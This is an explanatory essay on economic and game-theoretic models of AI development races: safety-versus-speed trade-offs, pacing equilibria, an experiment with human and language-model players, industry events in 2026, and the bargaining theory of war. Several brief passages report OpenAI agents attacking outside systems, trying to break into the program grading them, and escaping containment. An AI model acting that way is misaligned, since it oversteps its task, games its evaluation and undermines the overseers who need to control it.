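When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.2. The second team's AI would probably cause a disaster, but at full enmity the team considers defeat just as bad. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's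 safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so the danger is greatest when the race is close and enmity is high.

The model concerns openness about progress, so it is compatible with the earlier point that openness helps companies trust one another. A company can show rivals its precautions without showing them how close it is to finishing, though this will often be difficult in practice because an inspector who examines a company's tests also learns something about what it is testing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Even in their model, openness about progress does not always increase the danger. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both teams know each other's.

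The model leaves out a lot, including repeated choices, near misses and any influence from people outside the race. Its results also depend heavily on enmity. If e is 0, every team chooses full safety however many competitors it has, because a disaster would hurt the team and a rival's victory would not. Whether real developers race therefore depends on how bad they think losing would be, and governments and companies can influence that by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

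### More companies in the race

The table also shows that five teams are more dangerous than two. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI less safe. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

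*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about crowded races using a different, newer economic model. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. This resembles Tullock's lobbying contest, except that the extra spending on speed comes out of safety.

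They also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A policy such as limiting the computing power each firm can buy could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another. Mergers can sometimes reduce the danger, though they also concentrate power.

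### A disaster that both sides share

It is strange that a firm would race to build something it expects to be bad for itself. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes philosophy students who, when they first understand the argument that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, ask why people are still building it. The usual answer is that if one developer doesn't build it, another will.

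Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this answer into a model with two rivals. Whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S, usually close to zero. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The two payoffs are:

- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Being beaten: SπV − (1 − π)D

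The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival subtracts one line from the other.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 20, the probability of safety is 0.8, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each developer, and the loser of the race wins nothing. Going first has an expected payoff of 80 − 200 − 20 = −140. Being beaten has an expected payoff of −200, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 60. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 2,000 instead, the payoffs would be −340 and −400, and going first would still be better by 60.

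With these numbers, each side prefers going first to being beaten whenever the prize exceeds 25, but deployment is worth its risks to the side that goes first only if the prize exceeds 275. Tan calls the range between these limits the suicide region. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 525 while the lower limit stays at 25. When the catastrophe costs each side 1,000, someone who counted both sides' losses would want a prize of at least 525, so even the upper limit of 275 is too low for the two sides together.

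Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes restraint more attractive. In the AGI model, the state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway.

But this depends on the rival being about to deploy. If the rival would wait as long as its opponent did, going first would yield −140 and waiting would yield 0, so waiting would be better. The size of the catastrophe would then matter a great deal. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan also accepts that a model of the choice before the race can make mutual restraint stable. This is again the assurance game, in the case where each side expects the other to race. Tan has therefore shown that fear of an imminent rival can cancel out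 fear of a catastrophe, but not that rivals must expect each other to deploy.

Some developers also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7, it values being beaten at −300 and going first at 160 more than that. In this case a larger catastrophe adds to the urgency, and a loss of 2,000 raises the difference to 260. Tan reads the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. If somebody is certain to deploy AGI, a developer that is right about being safer reduces the danger by deploying first. But both sides can believe they are the safer one, and both will then hurry.

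For similar reasons, Tan expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. Two kinds of rule could close the suicide region in the model. The first would guarantee the loser a share of the prize, about 48 per cent in the example, so that neither side would deploy until deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined. The second would require each side to post a stake that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The stake would have to be 2,000, which is twice one side's loss in the catastrophe and twenty times the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller stake would still raise the lower limit somewhat.

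### A race game with thresholds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which two people, each acting as a company, choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move takes a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. A safe move earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe move earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later round, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each.

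The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk p multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. A player who finishes behind faces no such risk.

Two players who always play safe each expect 50 for the tie and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. A safe player facing an unsafe one loses the race and gets only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 from the rounds. The unsafe player wins 100 and earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 from the rounds, but keeps this total only with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe players tie and each expect (50 + 18) × (1 − p) = 68 × (1 − p).

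| A's strategy | B always plays safe | B always plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A always plays safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| A always plays unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Safe play is the best reply to a safe rival if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), so p must be at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515. Unsafe play is the best reply to an unsafe rival if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p can be at most 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p is above about 0.132. These three thresholds divide the possible values of p into four ranges.

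| Maximum risk p | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Unsafe, whatever the rival does | No dilemma, because both also prefer this result |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Unsafe, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better playing safe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | The same as the rival | Assurance game |
| Above 0.921 | Safe, whatever the rival does | No dilemma |

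Unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model, a larger private risk therefore restrains the players, because each can avoid it by playing safe. Within the assurance range, a player should play safe only if confident enough that the rival will too. The confidence required falls quickly as the risk rises, from 68 per cent at p = 0.6 to 3 per cent at p = 0.9.

When players can react to each other, someone who always plays safe is easy to exploit. A rival can make one unsafe move in the first round, play safe from then on and stay half a step ahead. In a nine-round race this wins the 100 with only one-ninth of the maximum risk, and even at p = 0.9 it is worth about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. Tit for tat does better, and was the only equilibrium at p = 0.9 when the experimenters compared it with three other strategies (always safe, always unsafe, and starting unsafe and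 then copying the rival).

### How people played

The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paid them partly according to their results. Different groups played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After the first round, these groups chose the unsafe option 64.0, 55.8 and 56.4 per cent of the time. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) rebuilt the experimenters' model of how successful strategies spread, which at its main setting predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent. People chose the unsafe option far less often than the model predicts at the two lower risk levels, and far more often at the highest.

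The experimenters had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. People did not play safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The 10 per cent group, which the experimenters added later, played about a third of a standard deviation less safely than the others, but 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in safety was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

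The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Adjusted for a player's own last move and position, the odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The link was weaker in the analysis the experimenters had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being one step further behind went with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the p-value rose to 0.113. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind went with slightly lower odds of choosing unsafe. The relation is hard to measure partly because unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to play unsafe.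 Pham and colleagues report that winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Fear of falling behind is a plausible reason for cutting corners, but this experiment offers only weak evidence for it.

The experiment also does not show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. A group of players racing only against the clock would have provided a comparison.

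### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, recorded 60 players' games for each model, and compared them with those of the 340 people. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent, close to GPT-5.4-nano.

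The models differed from people more in their patterns of play than in these averages. A computer sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them, while most of the models kept to a few. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. This may be partly because each model played against copies of itself, while people played against strangers with their own habits.

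The models also responded to different things. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk level, choosing unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at all three levels. Gemini 3 Flash chose unsafe 100 per cent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 per cent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 changed even more, choosing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but Pham and colleagues found that it predicted GPT-5-nano's choices poorly.

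They also tried races with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither shows the steady decline in safety that Armstrong and colleagues would predict as the number of rivals grows. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races don't isolate the effect of the number of players. In the same races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference.

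A short description of the company's boss had a much larger effect than any of this. Replacing the most cautious of six descriptions with the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If this carries over to real AI agents, what an owner tells an agent about risk could matter more than how close its rivals are.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", and they depended on which letter meant safe. A model that plays safe may therefore be responding to the word rather than to the risk.

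Both experiments also leave out harm to others, since a setback costs only the winner its earnings. People might take more care if an unsafe move could injure strangers, or less if strangers would bear most of the loss, and we can't tell which from either experiment.

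## When rivals can slow down together

In Tan's model, fear of a shared catastrophe cannot stop a race because the rival is about to deploy anyway. Companies that are still developing their AI have more choices. They can slow capability development so that safety work can keep up, which is called pacing, and speed up again if they see that a rival hasn't slowed down too. Under some conditions, companies that care only about profit will pace themselves without a law to force them.

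### Two firms and a safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is everything it has developed so far. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm exceeds it, both face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

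Suppose we count time in years and set g at 0.5. A firm's profit is e^(0.3A − 0.2B), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, so the firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. Both firms discount the future at 0.15 a year, and the hazard above the line is a constant h.

If both firms stay on the safety line, each develops at half speed and its profit grows at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05 a year. With a discount rate of 0.15, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows this fast is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year, but the firms risk losing everything at a rate of h a year. This has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate, so each firm's profit stream is worth 1/(0.15 + h − 0.1) = 1/(0.05 + h). Staying on the safety line is therefore worth more than racing when h exceeds 0.05.

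| Hazard h | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What survives as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race. Suppose they are level on the safety line and one firm expects the other to race whatever happens. The first firm gets 6.7 if it races too, but only 3.3 if it stays at half speed, because its rival crosses the line anyway and the slower firm faces the same hazard while losing ground. Both racing is an equilibrium, and so is both pacing. This is the assurance game again, except that the firms choose speeds instead of making a single choice about testing.

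The middle region runs from h = 0.05 to h = 0.15. When the two firms slow to half speed together, each gives up 0.15 a year in profit growth from its own progress but gets 0.1 back because its rival is also slower. The net cost is 0.05, so they gain from pacing if it removes a hazard larger than 0.05. A leader that slows alone gets nothing back and loses the full 0.15, but it removes the hazard until its rival catches up. Above 0.15, it therefore gains from a brief slowdown even against a rival that never stops racing, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

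These results concern strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety line. Firms that remember past conduct can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, much like company B's rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works in the middle region under the same condition, that pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

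The hazard in the top row, 0.02 a year, means an 18 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. That should worry everyone else, but the firms accept it because racing still earns them more. The model counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be readier to pace if they also bore some of the harm to others.

Better safety research raises the safety line and reduces what firms give up by staying on it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. How early pacing starts also matters. With h at 0.1, two level firms already past the line will pause only if they are no more than about 1.6 years of full-speed development beyond it, a gap that safety work would take just over three years to close. If they are further past the line, they prefer to keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while still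 in danger.

### What has to be true for danger to stop a race

The comparison between 3.3 and 6.7 is close to Tan's argument, but in Tan's model a single deployment decides the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down and resume later, each firm sees what the other is doing, and a leader that slows down makes both firms safer for a while. It can then be reasonable to expect restraint from a rival that shares the danger, because it has its own reasons to slow down.

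Fudenberg and Koh also assume that there is no finish line and that both firms have the same top speed, so a firm that falls behind can always stop the gap from growing by going at full speed. The assumption of equal top speeds may not hold if AI does much of the research that produces the next AI, because the leader's top speed could then exceed its rival's. A small lead might become permanent, and slowing down would be much more like losing. The model is therefore most convincing for a period when companies can still overtake one another.

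### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of L years between developing a model and releasing it, and assume that each firm sees only what the other has released. If g is 0.5, a firm that secretly goes to full speed gains half a year's development on its rival for every year of delay, and it can keep that lead even if the rival then races.

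With the same numbers, the formula implies that secrecy undermines pacing most when firms have only a weak interest in it. At h = 0.06, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, pacing can last only if the delay is at most one year. At h = 0.10, it can last with a delay of up to about 5.8 years, and at h = 0.15 or above, with any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When firms can keep changing speed, they can use this information to respond to cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level only once, so they use this knowledge mainly to judge how much risk they must take to win.

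Holding back releases may make the problem worse. In September 2026, Elon Musk of xAI said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would lengthen the delay without slowing anyone down. It might not reduce the danger either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's work creates no risk before release, but an AI system can evidently cause trouble before any customer has used it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

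### The prize and the unpaid share of the danger

A company might race because it wants to win or because others would bear most of the harm. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and each works towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. The earlier a lab reaches its goal, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

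Suppose each lab could arrive one month later, giving safety research more time. The labs would lose 0.25 per cent to discounting, so under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A lab deciding for itself counts only its own loss from the hazard its speed adds, not the losses of the other two, so it would want a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 per cent. Delaying would also lower its chance at the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

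| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to the final stage | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

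The probability under a common rule falls further, to 4.1 per cent, if every lab also puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety research.

How much of the gap between racing and the common rule is explained by the prize for speed depends on whether Gan removes the prize first or first makes each lab count all the harm from its own research. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each lab already counted all the harm, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the prize would then close only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm will take three times the risk for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains about 65 per cent of the gap. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the average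 falls to 44 per cent.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

Gan's most surprising result is that publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would race for the prize. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so the benefits of speed would be shared as widely as the danger, and no lab would have a private reason to go faster than the labs would jointly choose. But publication must be complete and immediate, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and private research brings back the reason to race. Foreign rivals can also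 read the findings, and the model leaves out people who might misuse them.

Gan's figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, and this choice partly explains the large role of the prize. When the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest leads the labs to choose 50 per cent.

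The common rule is also extreme. A research share of 0.06 per cent is roughly one eight-hundredth of the share that racing labs devote to research, and most people would call that a halt. Modest cuts achieve little in the model because computing power doubles every six months. Halving the research share, for example, delays the final stage only from 18 months to 22.

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again, but Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary pacing can hold. They differ largely because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so nobody can respond when a rival breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond as soon as they see a breach, so their result fits companies that can observe one another, while Gan's fits companies that cannot.

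### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics could fairly call this a retreat, though it also resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader slows down and the follower races to catch up. Such a policy is weak because several companies can each decide that their lead is too small to pause.

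OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in September after more trouble with agents it had failed to contain, the Associated Press reported. A company that has lost control of its own agents has good reason to stop whether or not its rivals do, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether rivals will restrain one another. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

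In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The letter described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. We would expect that pressure in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from the letter which game the companies are playing. But it does suggest that many insiders thought a common rule would change their employers' choices.

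In September, the head of Anthropic proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek international coordination. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company promised to limit its speed on its own. The order of the steps makes sense if Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden models, because companies need to see one another's progress before they can coordinate their pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

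Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each agreed to set up internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. It could still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs offset some of the gain by raising their research share to 75 per cent.

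The accord now has some deadlines, though none concerns the pace of AI development. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

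Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had forced the delay, so it is better evidence of deliberate restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But smaller research continued (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*), and in Gan's model even a year's delay by every lab would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

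It is also hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed one of more than a month. It also criticises Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training, since the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could settle both questions if they were free to publish their findings, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

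Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* records new models from OpenAI and Google in the same month. Some companies may still have slowed down, since they could have trained these models months earlier. To let outsiders follow the rate of progress, OpenAI proposed that companies publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would help only if the figures covered unreleased models and someone could verify them.

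By early December 2026, companies had paused for their own reasons, promised to let evaluators in and asked for rules, but they had not agreed on a common speed limit. This fits Gan's prediction about voluntary pledges reasonably well. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where rivals keep racing even though all would prefer to slow down, because none can count on the others to do the same.

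A limit on American companies would not bind their Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so it might shrink the lead less than people expect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, implies that even the whole lead is too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement between states.

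### Whether slowing down protects the companies in front

A leading company may also want its rivals to slow down so that it can keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is reasonable, since an outside auditor or a team of resident evaluators costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a big one.

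However, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses its lead under pacing, because it holds back at the safety line while the follower develops at full speed until the two are level. A limit on how far the most capable models can advance has the same effect, because it does not bind a company that is still behind. Gan's common rule instead gives every lab the same research share, so a lab that is ahead when the rule begins would tend to stay ahead. Leading companies that want to show good faith could support a limit on the most capable models, even though they would lose their lead.

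Neither model includes new companies entering the market, the case in which the objection is strongest. Incumbents could even use Gan's results to argue for keeping newcomers out. In those results, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. A government that took these numbers literally might restrict entry in the name of safety and end up with a few very powerful companies. It could instead weaken the incentive to race, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch to an AI model released later.

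Competition law is a related problem, because an agreement between rivals on how fast each will develop AI looks a lot like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but admits that an exemption could still do harm. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

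Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His argument is therefore much stronger against a private agreement among the leading companies than against a public rule. Amodei also wants legislation, but a law drafted largely by the companies it governs could still favour them, particularly if they chose the measure of progress and paid the people who checked it.

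## How AI can turn rivalry into armed or cyber conflict

A state that is losing a race can cut corners or catch up, as a company can, but it can also attack the leader. Whether AI makes such attacks more likely depends on why states fight. The best-known answer comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts with the puzzle that states go to war even though both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without the deaths and destruction.

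Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each of them, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. A difference in strength changes which divisions both sides prefer to war, but it doesn't explain why they would fight. If A would win 80 per cent of the time, war is worth 70 to A and 10 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90.

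Leaders sometimes fight because they are angry, or because other people will pay the costs. Fearon sets those cases aside and asks why sensible leaders who count the costs would still miss a better deal. He gives two main reasons. Each side may have private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff, and a side may be unable to bind itself to keep a deal later. (He also considers prizes that nobody can divide, but thinks they matter less because one side can usually compensate the other in some other way.)

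### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose A has to make B a final offer for the same territory without knowing how strong B is. B may be an ordinary opponent with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or it may have a secret AI-built cyber weapon that raises its chance to 80 per cent. An ordinary B will settle for 40, but a B with the weapon will fight if offered less than 70.

If A offers 70, B accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and A keeps 30. If A offers 40, B accepts if it is ordinary and A keeps 60, but if B has the weapon there is a war, which is worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to A. Suppose A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B has the weapon. The low offer is then worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5 to A on average, which is more than 30, so A makes it and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

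B could prevent this war by revealing the weapon, but A has little reason to trust the claim, because B would want A to believe it even if B had no such weapon. Proof might convince A, but it could also let A repair the software flaws that the weapon exploits. Many cyber weapons carry this risk, unlike missiles, which a state can parade without making them useless. An AI system's abilities are also hard to judge from outside.

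AI could also make bluffing harder. Systems that search satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages might reveal what a rival is building, or show that it has exaggerated its strength. Two states with a better idea of each other's strength are less likely to fight because one misjudged the other.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

States that know each other's strength exactly can still go to war if that strength is about to change. A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be weaker later.

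Suppose A and B are competing over something worth 100 in the present and 1,000 in the future, and a war now would decide who gets all of it. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whenever the war happens. B would win with probability 0.5 now but only 0.2 later, because A is about to finish a powerful AI system.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,100 − 10 = 540.
- If B keeps the peace, it can expect at most 100 + 210 = 310.

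The 100 in the second line is the whole value of the present, the most A could give up now. The 210 is the most B could get later, because a war would by then be worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 10 = 790 to A, and A would not settle for less.

B therefore attacks, even though A has done nothing hostile. War is worth only 540 to each side, whereas splitting everything evenly would give each 550. But an even split would require A to hand over 500 in the future, when it could insist on giving B no more than 210. B knows this, so it cannot rely on A's promise to share evenly. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is better for both sides fails because one side could not be held to it later.

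With these numbers, a smaller shift would also make B prefer to fight, as long as its later chance of winning fell below 0.43. If the chance fell only to 0.45, A could make up for the loss by giving B a larger share now. Slow changes are safer because the rising side can make concessions along the way. AI could be unusually dangerous if it automates AI research and turns a small lead into a large one within months. But armed forces have to buy equipment, connect it and learn to use it before a better AI model makes them stronger, which gives the rising side time to negotiate.

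A more destructive war would also deter B. If fighting did 125 or more in damage to each side instead of 10, B would prefer even the unfavourable peace. A war between nuclear powers would presumably do far more damage than that, so a state that feared a rival's AI would probably look for a smaller form of attack.

Better monitoring could have prevented the war over the secret weapon, but in this example B attacks because it can see the shift coming. Monitoring helps here if the two sides also agree on a limit. If A promised not to finish its system and B could verify this, B's chance of winning would stay at 0.5 and it would have no reason to attack.

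Some commitments might also be easier to keep if AI systems carried them out. A could put a system in charge of sharing the benefits of its technology, let B inspect the code and give up the power to switch it off. The last step is hard because a state that has just become dominant can usually find a way to take back control. AI systems could carry out threats in the same way. If each side set a system to retaliate automatically, hoping to frighten the other into giving way, neither could back down after a mistake. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders, though accounts differ on how much of the decision it left to people.

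### Less time to decide

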